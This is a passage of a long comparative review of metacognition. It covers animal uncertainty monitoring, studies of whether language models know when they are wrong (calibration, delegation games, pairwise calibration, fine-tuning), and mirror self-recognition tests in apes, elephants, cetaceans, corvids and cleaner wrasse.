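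Including the other species would add less evidence than it appears to. Jays, crows and ravens belong to one family, so if their common ancestor monitored its uncertainty, their successes count as only one piece of evidence. Dolphins are more informative because their lineage split from that of primates more than 95 million years ago, but the dolphin evidence comes from one animal.

With small samples, whether a species passes also depends partly on luck. Three of the seven Eurasian jays tested by Loconsole and colleagues met the researchers' standard. If they had tested only three of those birds, chosen at random, to match the number of crows in Goto and Watanabe's study, there would have been about a one in nine chance that none passed. Reviews might then have listed Eurasian jays as failing.

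Differences in training are harder to correct for. The ravens needed between 30 and 92 training trials, while laboratory monkeys often work at computerized tests for years. Longer training can make a species look better in two ways, by teaching the animals how to use the option to decline and by giving them more chances to learn which questions rarely earn a reward. Only the second undermines the result, so a researcher can't just subtract the whole effect of training.

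Scoring differs too. In their review of information seeking, Qu and colleagues count an animal as passing if it succeeded at least once. By that measure, 100% of ravens passed, compared with 85% of scrub-jays, 82% of rats, 64% of pigeons and 38% of dogs. But the ravens looked on nearly every trial, whether or not they needed to.

Researchers also tend to pick species that they expect to do well. Loconsole and colleagues chose jays partly because these birds remember hidden food and take account of what other birds can see. When animals do fail, the results may never be published. Qu and colleagues could not get the data from two unpublished 1989 studies, one of six rats and one of six pigeons. They found no statistical sign of publication bias, but with only 11 papers they could easily have missed it.

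Comparing individuals within a species would avoid the problems of ancestry and of different bodies and senses. Researchers already give pigeons and mice batteries of learning tasks to estimate general ability, and they could add a test of uncertainty monitoring with forced trials and new stimuli. They would need far more animals than any of these studies used. Qu and colleagues suggest following ManyPrimates, a project in which many laboratories pool their animals and run the same experiment.

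## Whether language models know when they are likely to be wrong

Recent studies disagree about whether more capable language models are better at telling when they are wrong, even though models are in some ways easier to compare than animals. Researchers can ask dozens of models the same questions in the same words, without first spending months training them to use a lever or a third paddle.

### Early evidence that larger models judge themselves better

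Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They first examined calibration, or how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. On multiple-choice questions, larger models were better calibrated in almost every case.

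Good calibration does not guarantee metacognitive sensitivity. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and gives every answer a 70% probability of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify the mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also had each model judge whether its own answers to questions on subjects such as trivia, arithmetic and programming were true. Larger models were usually better at this too. Keeping only the answers that a model rated as more likely true than false raised accuracy, and raised it more for larger models.

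"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also describes training models to estimate, from a question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. The largest model estimated an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the estimate to 78%.

A model could estimate its chances of answering correctly just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, the researchers compared two models of the same size, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. A's average estimate was 46% for questions only A got right and 41% for questions only B got right. B's was 48% for its own questions and 41% for A's. The estimates therefore reflected some knowledge of each model's own strengths, but the difference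 was only five to seven percentage points.

These experiments test the effect of size fairly cleanly, because the four models had the same design and training. Commercial models differ in many ways besides size, including post-training. Kadavath and colleagues found that a version of their model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until they adjusted a setting that controls how strongly it favors its most likely answer.

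### Two games based on animal research

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models act on their confidence, since they can imitate how humans talk about being unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model can either answer a question or hand it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The prompt includes earlier rounds, from which the model can estimate the teammate's accuracy.

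When a model hands over a question, it is doing much the same as a monkey that skips one. Ackerman also had something similar to forced trials, because each model had already answered all the questions in an earlier test. If a model monitors its uncertainty, it should hand over the questions it got wrong in that test more often than the ones it got right.

But a model might also hand over questions that merely look hard, just as a pigeon can learn to skip certain stimuli. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's length, topic and answer type and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated the partial correlation between past success and the decision to answer, which is the correlation that remains after removing the influence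 of these variables.

The highest partial correlation was about 0.3, across 17 models and four sets of questions. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer and more capable models did better, and this trend was statistically significant on three sets. Ackerman also compared the models' decisions with how evenly they had spread their probabilities across the possible answers in the earlier test. This correlation reached nearly 0.5, partly because confident wrong answers do not lower it.

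These abilities seldom helped the team. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better teammate would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. It was neither the newest nor the most capable model in the study. OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, strongly preferred to answer, which could hide good monitoring. Several models also followed misleading cues. For example, they handed over more questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those.

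In the Second Chance Game, a model is given a question it has answered before, told that its earlier answer was wrong but not shown that answer, and asked for a different one. The model has to work out what it would have said, then avoid saying it. Because models sometimes change their answers for no obvious reason, Ackerman also ran a version in which they were told only that the earlier answer had been lost. The best models made about half of the possible improvement over that baseline. For example, a model would do this by changing 20% of its answers when told they were lost and 60% when told they were wrong.

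More capable models tended to do better at this game too, but a model could also raise its score by answering at random, choosing implausible answers or becoming more erratic. Ackerman could check for these strategies in 12 models or model versions. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini improved on both sets of questions in a way that none of the strategies could explain. GPT-4o Mini is a small model, and all three come from OpenAI, so something in OpenAI's training may matter more here than capability.

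### Accuracy and monitoring in 20 models

Cacioli gave 20 models a battery of 524 items and let them withdraw their answers. The results give little evidence that accuracy and monitoring are related in either direction. Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two scores, and with 20 models, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.56. Some models did rank differently on the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, came ninth for accuracy but had the largest average gap between the shares of wrong and right answers it withdrew. The paper describes the rankings as "largely inverted", but inverted rankings would produce a strong negative correlation.

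Part of the apparent inversion comes from several Gemini models, which were among the most accurate but kept nearly all their answers. Their near-zero gaps may reflect a bias toward keeping answers, like that of capuchins that prefer to guess, rather than poor monitoring.

Some scores also depend on very few mistakes. On a task about comparing quantities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 93 percentage points, one of the most striking results in the paper. Its accuracy was 97.7% on 88 items, which means 86 right answers and two wrong ones. It must have withdrawn both wrong answers and six of the right ones:

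2/2 − 6/86 = 100% − 7% = 93%

If it had kept one of the two wrong answers, the gap would have been 43 points. Its average over the five tasks would have fallen from 39.4 to 29.4, assuming the tasks count equally, and it would have dropped from first place to fourth. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 88 items right, so we can't calculate a gap for it on this task.

Cacioli also compared models of different sizes within three families, using a 90-item calibration task. The gap shrank with size in Alibaba's Qwen models, grew in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and stayed about the same in Google's Gemma models. This is good evidence that larger models don't always monitor themselves better, but the trends within each family are less reliable. The largest Qwen model, which is specialized for programming, had the smallest gap of the three Qwen models on this task (11 points) but the largest average gap across all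 five tasks (31 points). The increase in the GPT-5.4 models is more convincing because it appears both on this task and in the average.

### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

A model could do well on many of these tests by recognizing which questions are hard for language models in general. Nisbett and Bellows found something similar in people, whose accounts of what influenced them were often no better than an outsider's guess. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to that model. They gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and asked beforehand whether they could answer each one.

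The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard. They differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered "no". In a set of general-knowledge questions, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence.

To find out whether the remaining differences meant anything, Moran and Whiting measured pairwise calibration. This is the extent to which, when one model is more confident than another about a question, it also does better on it. For example, suppose that models A and B each face 100 questions:

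- On 40 easy questions, both say they can answer, and both are right.
- On 40 very hard questions, both say they can't answer, and both are wrong.
- On the other 20, only one of them is confident, and only one of them is right.

If the confident model is right on 10 of the last 20 questions, each model has correctly predicted its own result on 90 of the 100. Their pairwise calibration is still 0, because when the models disagree, their confidence is no better than chance at showing which one to trust. The calibration would be 1 if the confident model were right on all 20.

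The real values were close to 0, averaging 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions, 0.025 on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 0.072 on an easier set. Even these small values can be misleading, because a model that is both better and more confident than another on everything will usually be right when they disagree, even if it doesn't know which particular questions suit it. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics problems.

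On those problems, the effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting exclude this because they are looking for knowledge of an ability that does not depend on using that ability. But trying something is a good way to find out whether you can do it. People usually check whether they know the capital of Mongolia by trying to recall it. A model that does the same is monitoring its uncertainty in a useful way, although it may have no separate sense of what it knows.

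To measure confidence more precisely, Moran and Whiting also asked one or two models on each benchmark about their ability 20 times per question. In six of seven cases, the average judgment of all the models predicted which questions a model would get right better than that model's own confidence did. The comparison is a little unfair to the single model, since averaging across models cancels out individual mistakes. The average might predict better even if each model knew something about itself.

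On half of the benchmarks, a simple program predicted the model's success better than the model's own confidence did. The program used the question and counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning. The reasoning therefore contained information about the model's chances of success that its confidence did not reflect.

Each model may also have few strengths and weaknesses of its own to predict. On the general-knowledge questions, a single factor accounted for about 68% of the variation in which questions the models got right. If models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, they need little more than a general sense of difficulty to predict their own errors. But even this shared sense was rough, correlating at 0.59 with actual difficulty across all the questions and at only 0.23 across those on which the models differed substantially.

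Despite these results, some models may have some knowledge of their own strengths. A yes-or-no answer discards a lot of information, and the small differences that Kadavath and colleagues found could easily be lost. But the models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, so if general capability brought much self-specific knowledge, comparisons between the newer models should have shown it. On the easier mathematics problems, pairs of reasoning models showed no significant effect.

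### The case for an effect of size

In their survey of the field, Liu and colleagues report a consistent association between a model's size and its metacognitive ability. However, they cite only three studies for it, and one of those is about detecting concepts planted in a model's activations, which is a different ability. They also warn that the data come from only a few models, which either have fewer than nine billion parameters or are commercial and of unknown size.

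In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, another of the three papers, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. They measured sensitivity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 0.20, 0.29 and 0.64. Sensitivity clearly rose with size, but these are only three models from one family. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of the questions correctly and scored 0.68 for sensitivity, barely more than the largest Qwen model tested, which answered 50% correctly.

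Park and colleagues then trained the Qwen models to judge their own knowledge. They made many slightly altered copies of each model and scored each copy on whether it answered correctly and whether it judged correctly that it knew the answer. They then shifted the model toward the copies that did best. After this training, the three models had sensitivity scores of 0.93, 1.02 and 0.94, so the larger models no longer had an advantage. These scores were similar to those of GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95).

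This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the models' self-knowledge directly. The smallest model became much better at judging what it knew, while its accuracy on the questions fell slightly, from 43% to 42%. A model therefore does not need high capability to have moderate sensitivity, at least on trivia. The models may have learned to spot familiar-looking questions, but the training also helped them judge whether they knew invented facts that they had learned beforehand, even though they had not practiced this on those facts.

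### How the test affects the answer

Moran and Whiting's models judge a question before trying it, while Cacioli's models judge an answer they have just given. The second task is more like proofreading than predicting an exam result, because the model can look for mistakes in its answer. Someone could be good at proofreading but poor at predicting their exam results, or the reverse.

The way a model expresses its confidence also matters. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models to answer up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of these models, 20 had also taken the earlier battery, and their sensitivity on one test had no correlation with their sensitivity on the other. The trends with size changed too:

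| Model | Gap between withdrawal rates on the calibration task (points) | Chance that a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 30.1 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 235B | 21.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 11.2 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17.1 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.4 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 18.3 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 0.57 |

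When the models give ratings, Qwen's decline disappears and GPT-5.4 does no better than its mini version. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept nearly all its answers in the battery, scored a respectable 0.77 with ratings, so its failure to withdraw wrong answers does not mean it had no information about which ones were wrong. By contrast, the Gemma 3 models in the table withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, but their ratings were nearly useless.

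The choice of rating scale can affect the results, and processing the ratings can introduce errors. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Dai in which more than 75% of the ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three numbers, and a 0–20 scale gave better metacognitive efficiency. In the first version of the atlas, Cacioli's software recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find a rating, which happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers. The model appeared to have almost no sensitivity (0.53), and Cacioli inferred that training mattered more than size. With the false ratings removed, the score was 0.80, and Cacioli withdrew the inference.

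As models improve, they make too few mistakes for researchers to measure well whether they know when they are likely to be wrong. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, a 2026 pilot study, tested five GPT models on 108 medical questions. GPT-5 had the highest metacognitive sensitivity (0.92), but GPT-4.1 nano (0.87) beat the larger GPT-4.1 mini (0.79). The researchers could not estimate a score for GPT-5.5, the newest model, apparently because the test was too easy for it. Harder questions would help, but giving each model different questions would make comparisons less direct.

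Most of these scores also do not correct for skill at the task, which favors more capable models. In the atlas, Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most accurate models and had the highest sensitivity (0.81), while the small Gemma 3 1B came last on both. But Gemini 3 Flash matched Opus 4.6's accuracy of 95%, and its sensitivity was only 0.73. Capability may help somewhat, but accuracy alone does not explain the differences in sensitivity.

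Cacioli examined some of these improvements by looking at questions that an older model had got wrong with high confidence. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, sensitivity rose from 0.57 to 0.77. The newer model answered 83% of those questions correctly but was almost as confident as before about the ones it still got wrong, so its sensitivity rose mainly because it made fewer confident mistakes. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, sensitivity rose from 0.71 to 0.80, and the newer model's confidence in the answers it still got wrong fell from 89 to 81. That looks like a real improvement in monitoring, but sensitivity stayed at about 0.8 in later versions of Opus, even though they were more accurate.

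## The mirror test in apes, cetaceans, elephants and corvids

Recognizing oneself in a mirror uses a different kind of self-model from judging one's own answers. The animal feels its body move, sees a body in the mirror moving the same way, and has to work out that they are the same body. Most animals never seem to do this, however long they spend with the mirror.

### Gallup's experiment

In 1970, Gordon Gallup gave young wild-born chimpanzees 10 days each with a full-length mirror, alone in a small cage in an otherwise empty room. As Gallup recounts in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), they first bobbed, called and made threats, as they would at a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days, they started using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces.

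Gallup doubted that others would trust his reading of this behavior, so he devised the mark test. He anesthetized each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with red dye. He had tested the dye on his own skin and could not smell or feel it. Once the chimpanzees had recovered, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it. They touched the marks more than 25 times as often when the mirror was back, and some then examined or sniffed their fingers. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the same marks and treated the reflection as another animal, so the first group had apparently learned to recognize themselves during the 10 days.

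Later researchers added a sham mark, which feels like the real one but is invisible, to check that the animal is not just responding to being touched. They also describe a usual sequence of behavior in animals that come to recognize themselves. The animals first treat the reflection as another animal, then inspect the mirror, for example by looking behind it. Next comes what researchers call contingency testing, in which the animals make odd, repetitive movements, as if checking whether the reflection will copy them. Finally, they use the mirror to look at themselves. Many researchers give the mark test only to animals that reach this last stage.

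The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that Gallup's chimpanzees might have touched the marks more often because the anesthetic was wearing off. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito reply in *The Mirror Test* that most researchers wait for a full recovery, sometimes for more than 24 hours, and that some have secretly marked chimpanzees without anesthetic and got the same result. A fading anesthetic would also make touching increase gradually, but chimpanzees touch the marks most when the mirror first appears and then lose interest. They also largely ignore the unmarked eyebrow and ear. These replies are convincing, at least for chimpanzees.

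### Chimpanzees pass more often than gorillas

Even chimpanzees often fail the mirror test. Prior, Schwarz and Güntürkün (2008) report in *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* that of the 92 chimpanzees Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tested, only 21 clearly used the mirror to explore their own bodies. About 75% of young adults did so, but the behavior was much rarer in younger and older animals. Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021) report in *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* that nine passed the mark test, which is 10% of all the chimpanzees but nearly half of those that had clearly explored their bodies.

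Orangutans also pass, and several bonobos have used mirrors to examine themselves. Gorillas have a mixed record. *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas* (Suarez and Gallup, 1981) included a control for indifference to marks, in which the experimenter also marks a spot the animal can see directly, such as the wrist. The gorillas touched the marks they could see directly but did not use the mirror to find the ones on their faces.

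Gorillas tend to avoid looking at the face in the mirror, which could keep them from learning that the face is their own. But Gallup and colleagues report that when experimenters angle two mirrors so that eye contact is impossible, animals that fail the test may behave less socially but still don't start examining themselves. Most gorillas tested have not passed, but a few have, including one that had lived closely with people from an early age. So gorillas can probably learn to recognize themselves.

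### What training does for monkeys

Monkeys almost always fail the mirror test without training. Gallup gave macaques up to 21 days with a mirror in his first study, and later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours over five months, but none passed. Another group tried to teach a baboon to recognize itself by rewarding it with raisins, but that also failed.

Monkeys have some understanding of mirrors. When they see food or a person reflected, they can learn to turn around and find the real thing. Capuchins and spider monkeys fail the mark test but do not treat their reflection as they would a stranger, so they may understand something about it. Gallup and colleagues add that among macaques and capuchins, skill with tools was unrelated to self-recognition.

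In 2015, Liangtang Chang and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys with a laser that irritated the skin and produced a spot visible in the mirror, so the monkeys could feel and see the spot at the same time. After this training, the monkeys used mirrors without prompting to inspect parts of their bodies they could not normally see.

Many researchers discount results that depend on training. De Waal insists in Live Science's *Which animals can recognize themselves in the mirror?* that an animal must inspect the mark without training or rewards. The standard example of a trained result is a 1981 experiment in which Robert Epstein and colleagues rewarded pigeons for pecking at marks on their bodies. Gallup and colleagues compare this to teaching people the answers to an IQ test. After learning to peck the marks, the pigeons did not go on to preen in front of the mirror.

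But Chang's monkeys did well by that standard. *Through the looking glass* (Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them from the pigeons because the monkeys went beyond what the experimenters had taught them. Banning all training may also hold monkeys to a higher standard than people, since parents usually tell children who is in the mirror, as Gallup acknowledges.

The laser training may have revealed an ability that the monkeys already had, or it may have created one, but it is unlikely to have made them more intelligent in general. Similarly, when Park and colleagues trained small language models specifically to judge their own knowledge, the models' self-modeling improved without a matching rise in capability.

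### An elephant that passed once

Elephants can reach most of their bodies with their trunks, so researchers can score them much as they score apes. An early study of two Asian elephants found no self-recognition, but its mirror was fairly small and the animals could not touch it. For *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) therefore built one almost 2.5 meters tall and strong enough for an elephant to explore. Three females at the Bronx Zoo, Happy, Maxine and Patty, spent much more time near the mirror when it was uncovered. None reacted to the reflection as they would to another elephant. All three ate in front of the mirror, and Maxine used her trunk to pull her ear toward it.

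The keepers then painted a white X on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible sham mark on the other. During her visits to the mirror and in the 90 seconds after leaving it, Happy touched her head 12 times, always on or near the visible mark. Maxine and Patty touched neither mark. The researchers marked Happy again twice more that month and once two months later, but she did not touch the marks.

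Happy's 12 touches are hard to explain by smell or feel, particularly as she ignored the later marks, which should have felt the same. The researchers did not run a control with a visible mark and the mirror covered, because they feared that another elephant in the yard would notice the mark. Happy may have failed the later tests only because she had learned the marks were harmless.

### Scoring animals without hands

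The mirror test is harder to interpret in dolphins than in chimpanzees, which can respond very specifically by reaching for a mark on their eyebrow. Because a dolphin can't reach, researchers have to judge whether it is turning the marked part of its body toward the mirror to see the mark, or just turning as it constantly does when it swims.

In 2001, Diana Reiss and Lori Marino reported that two bottlenose dolphins used a mirror to look at ink marks on their bodies. Science News' *Dolphins may seek selves in mirror images* reports that the dolphins ignored sham marks before they received any real ones. After a real mark, however, they also went to the mirror when marked only with water, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Do Dolphins Have a Sense of Self?* A dolphin that recognizes itself might well check the mirror after being touched, but this result means that touch alone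 could send a dolphin there.

Critics also objected to how the researchers classified the dolphins' movements. Dolphins that hurried to the mirror might have wanted company after an unusual experience. And if they had understood that the mark was harmless, it is surprising that they kept returning to the mirror for so long. Morrison and Reiss (2018), in *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins*, tried to classify behavior more finely in two young dolphins over three years, but Loth and colleagues found it unclear how the pair decided which movements were self-directed. Some researchers also credit killer whales with self-recognition because the whales seem to test the mirror with repetitive movements. *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* points out that such testing comes before self-recognition and does not demonstrate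 it.

Loth and colleagues timed how long each eye faced the mirror, so they did not have to classify the dolphins' movements. They put dye around both eyes of four dolphins so that both sides would feel the same. On some trials, the dye was yellow around one eye and transparent around the other, while on others it was transparent around both. Three dolphins spent longer at the mirror when they had a yellow mark. The three males usually swam past with their right eyes toward the mirror, but this preference reversed when the yellow dye was on the left. The fourth dolphin, Darwin, did not use the mirror. He turned his marked side toward the water's surface, which reflects light from below, but it is uncertain what he could see there.

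A dolphin that mistook its reflection for another dolphin might behave the same way if it found yellow marks interesting. To test this, Loth and colleagues timed how long dolphins looked at a marked companion through a net, and found that the color of the dye made no difference. This result weakens the alternative explanation, but it comes from only the two dolphins at one of the two sites. The experiment is still the best available evidence that dolphins use mirrors to inspect themselves.

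The beluga evidence is weaker. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (Mildener, Buchman et al., 2026) analyzes recordings made in 2001 of four belugas at the New York Aquarium. Two of the whales rarely approached the mirror. At the mirror, the other two, Natasha and her seven-year-old daughter Maris, rolled over, opened their mouths, and blew bubbles and bit them. The researchers counted 35 self-directed actions by Natasha at the mirror and 68 by Maris, compared with four and none at a clear panel. But the whales spent much less time at the panel. Maris was there for only about three minutes in 23 hours, so she had little chance to perform such actions there.

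Natasha passed one of her 13 mark tests in the analysis, and Maris passed none of her 15. Natasha passed her third test, in which she had a mark behind her right ear. She turned that area toward the mirror for 187 of the 220 seconds she spent there, compared with eight of 23 seconds before the trainers marked her that day. She had not turned sham marks toward the mirror in earlier tests. She also repeatedly pressed the marked area against the mirror, possibly because it itched.

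Natasha passed one of 13 mark tests, but she did not visit the mirror after being marked in the last 10, so she had only three opportunities to pass. The result makes self-recognition in belugas plausible, but it depends on a single session with one whale.

### Stickers on crows and magpies

Prior and colleagues tested five hand-raised magpies in 2008. They put a colored sticker on each bird's throat, where the bird could not see it directly, and used a black sticker on the black feathers as a sham mark. Each bird had two trials with each kind of sticker in front of a mirror, and two with each in front of a non-reflective plate. Two magpies, Gerti and Goldie, scratched or pecked at the marked area significantly more when they had a colored sticker and a mirror. They stopped after removing the sticker. This was the first evidence that a non-mammal could recognize itself in a mirror.

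*Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems* (Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez, 2014) repeated the procedure with nine jackdaws. The birds were very interested in the mirror, but they touched and removed the stickers about as often in front of cardboard as in front of the mirror. They could apparently feel the stickers on their throats. Parishar and colleagues saw the same problem in zebra finches, which pulled off small stickers within seconds, so the researchers switched to paint for that species.

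The magpies Gerti and Goldie rarely touched their colored stickers without a mirror, so feeling the stickers does not by itself explain the result. But when Soler and colleagues later tested eight magpies, none passed, and most of the touching happened in front of the board rather than the mirror. The first result may have been partly luck.

Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*, used food coloring instead of stickers. They trained ravens and azure-winged magpies to accept marking voluntarily, tested them in their home aviaries, and compared them with carrion crows from an earlier study. None of the three species passed. They also list the results of earlier corvid studies:

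| Species | Type of mark | Birds that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasian magpie, first study | Sticker | 2 of 5 |
| Eurasian magpie, second study | Sticker | 0 of 8 |
| House crow, first study | Sticker | 4 of 6 |
| House crow, second study | Sticker | 0 of 5 |
| Clark's nutcracker | Sticker | 1 of 10 |
| Jackdaw | Sticker | 0 of 9 |
| California scrub-jay | Sticker | 0 of 7 |
| Hooded crow | Piece of newsprint | 0 of 6 |
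| Carrion crow, two studies | Chalk or food coloring | 0 of 19 |
| Azure-winged magpie, two studies | Powder or food coloring | 0 of 13 |
| Common raven | Food coloring | 0 of 10 |

Altogether, seven of the 56 birds with stickers or newsprint passed, but none of the 42 with chalk, powder or food coloring did. This casts doubt on the positive results, though magpies and house crows, the two species with more than one success, have been tested only with stickers. The second house crow study, by Parishar and colleagues, also complicates the idea that stickers produce false successes, because none of its crows passed even though its stickers were more than twice as heavy as those in the first study and should have been easier to feel. Individual house crows and magpies may differ a lot from others of their species, or the early successes may have been flukes. Testing more birds of both species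 with paint would help to settle the question.

### Why an animal that knows itself might fail

An animal may not care about a mark. Elephants, for example, throw dust and mud over themselves, so a little paint on the head may not bother them. A control mark that the animal can see directly helps detect this indifference, but only six of the 13 corvid mark tests that Vanhooland and colleagues list included one.

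Some animals avoid the mirror. Baciadonna, Cornero and colleagues (2023), in *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, offered seven jays identical food in front of a mirror and in front of a wooden panel, and all seven took more from the panel. Corvids are often afraid of new things, and the jays showed so little interest in the mirror that the researchers never gave them a mark test. Other Eurasian jays had shown some ability to monitor their uncertainty in Loconsole and colleagues' experiment with cups, so a lack of results with mirrors need not mean that an animal has no self-knowledge in general.

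Vision may also be the wrong sense to test. Dogs, which rely heavily on smell, do not pass the mirror test. In 2017, Alexandra Horowitz let dogs sniff containers holding their own urine, with or without an added odor. The dogs sniffed longer when their own scent had been changed, and longer than they sniffed the added odor alone, so novelty was not the whole explanation. The experiment is a smell-based equivalent of the mark test, but it is weaker evidence of self-recognition because a dog could notice that a familiar smell had changed without recognizing the smell as its own.

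Dale and Plotnik (2017) tested body awareness without a mirror in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*. They asked elephants to hand over a stick attached by rope to the mat the elephants were standing on. The elephants stepped off the mat more often when standing on it would have stopped them from passing the stick. They might have learned this from the resistance of the rope, but the task at least suits an elephant's body and interests.

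The clearest false negatives come from human children. Most children in Western countries pass by the age of two, but in a study by Tanya Broesch and colleagues, only two of 82 children from rural Kenya passed. The other 80 almost certainly had a sense of themselves. They may have been less familiar with mirrors, or thought it improper to touch the mark in front of a stranger.

### Does passing follow intelligence?

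There is some evidence that self-recognition tracks general capability within a species. Vanhooland and colleagues cite a study by Carla Krachun and others in which chimpanzees that showed signs of recognizing themselves did better overall on tests of social intelligence. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities never learn to recognize their reflections. But some chimpanzees might do better on both kinds of test because they are comfortable with people and interested in experiments. The Kenyan results also show that failing a mirror test can be badly misleading.

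Great apes usually outperform monkeys on other tests, but the mirror test divides them more sharply. The difference could reflect ancestry as much as intelligence, because the great apes are closely related to one another. Gorillas have larger brains than chimpanzees but pass less often. Gibbons, the smaller-brained apes, have mostly failed. Their failure fits a link with brain size, but it also fits Povinelli and Cant's climbing hypothesis, since gibbons are light enough to swing through trees without bending most branches much. However, that hypothesis can't explain why dolphins and elephants have passed.

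Researchers chose to test dolphins, elephants and belugas partly because these animals have large brains and complex social lives. The mirror studies therefore can't show that self-recognition is rarer in less intelligent mammals. Researchers would need to test many more of those mammals under suitable conditions. Mirror results also don't match results on other tests very closely. Asian elephants came last on MacLean and colleagues' A-not-B task, yet one Asian elephant passed the mark test.

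The mismatch between general capability and mark-test performance is greatest in corvids. Ravens and jackdaws match great apes at holding back an unhelpful movement, but none of the 19 that took the mark test passed. Vanhooland and colleagues conclude that a large brain relative to body size, a complex social life and advanced cognition are not enough to predict success. Either these birds do not recognize themselves, in which case high capability does not guarantee mirror self-recognition, or they do, and the mark test is too unreliable to rank species by how well they know themselves.

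## The cleaner wrasse and what passing the mirror test shows

Ravens and jackdaws fail the mark test, but the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish whose brain weighs less than a gram, appears to pass it. Cleaner wrasse eat parasites and mucus off the skin of larger fish. In four studies published between 2019 and 2024, a group in Osaka marked the throats of 36 cleaner wrasse that had lived with a mirror for at least a week, and 35 of them scraped their throats when they could see their reflections. No other nonhuman species has done so well in a sample of that size. If the fish are recognizing themselves, mirror self-recognition does not require a large brain. Otherwise, some of the other animals that have passed the test may not be recognizing themselves either.

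### The first report

In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) gave each of 10 wild-caught fish a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections, mostly on the first day. Over the next few days they made odd movements in front of the mirror, such as approaching it upside down, about 36 times an hour. They didn't do this when they saw a real wrasse behind glass.

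A wrasse can't touch its throat, but many fish rub themselves against rocks or sand to get rid of parasites. The researchers injected brown gel under the throat skin of four wrasse, leaving a spot that looked like a parasite. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all. None did so before they were marked, when the mark was transparent, or when the mark was brown but the mirror was covered. The researchers also marked four fish on the head, but did not count their scraping because fish often scrape their faces without a mark.

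The fish's earlier behavior fits the usual sequence less neatly. Three fish had shown little aggression and few odd movements, and the researchers counted them as failing the early stages. Yet one of these three scraped the most, 16 times. So only two fish went through the whole sequence and then scraped.

Kohda and colleagues offered three interpretations of the result. The fish might fail the test because its scraping is not directed at its own body. It might pass and be self-aware, as Gallup's view of the test implies. Or it might pass without being self-aware, in which case the test does not measure self-awareness. They preferred the last interpretation and suggested that a wrasse can treat what it sees in a mirror as part of its body without having any wider concept of itself.

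### Does the fish really pass?

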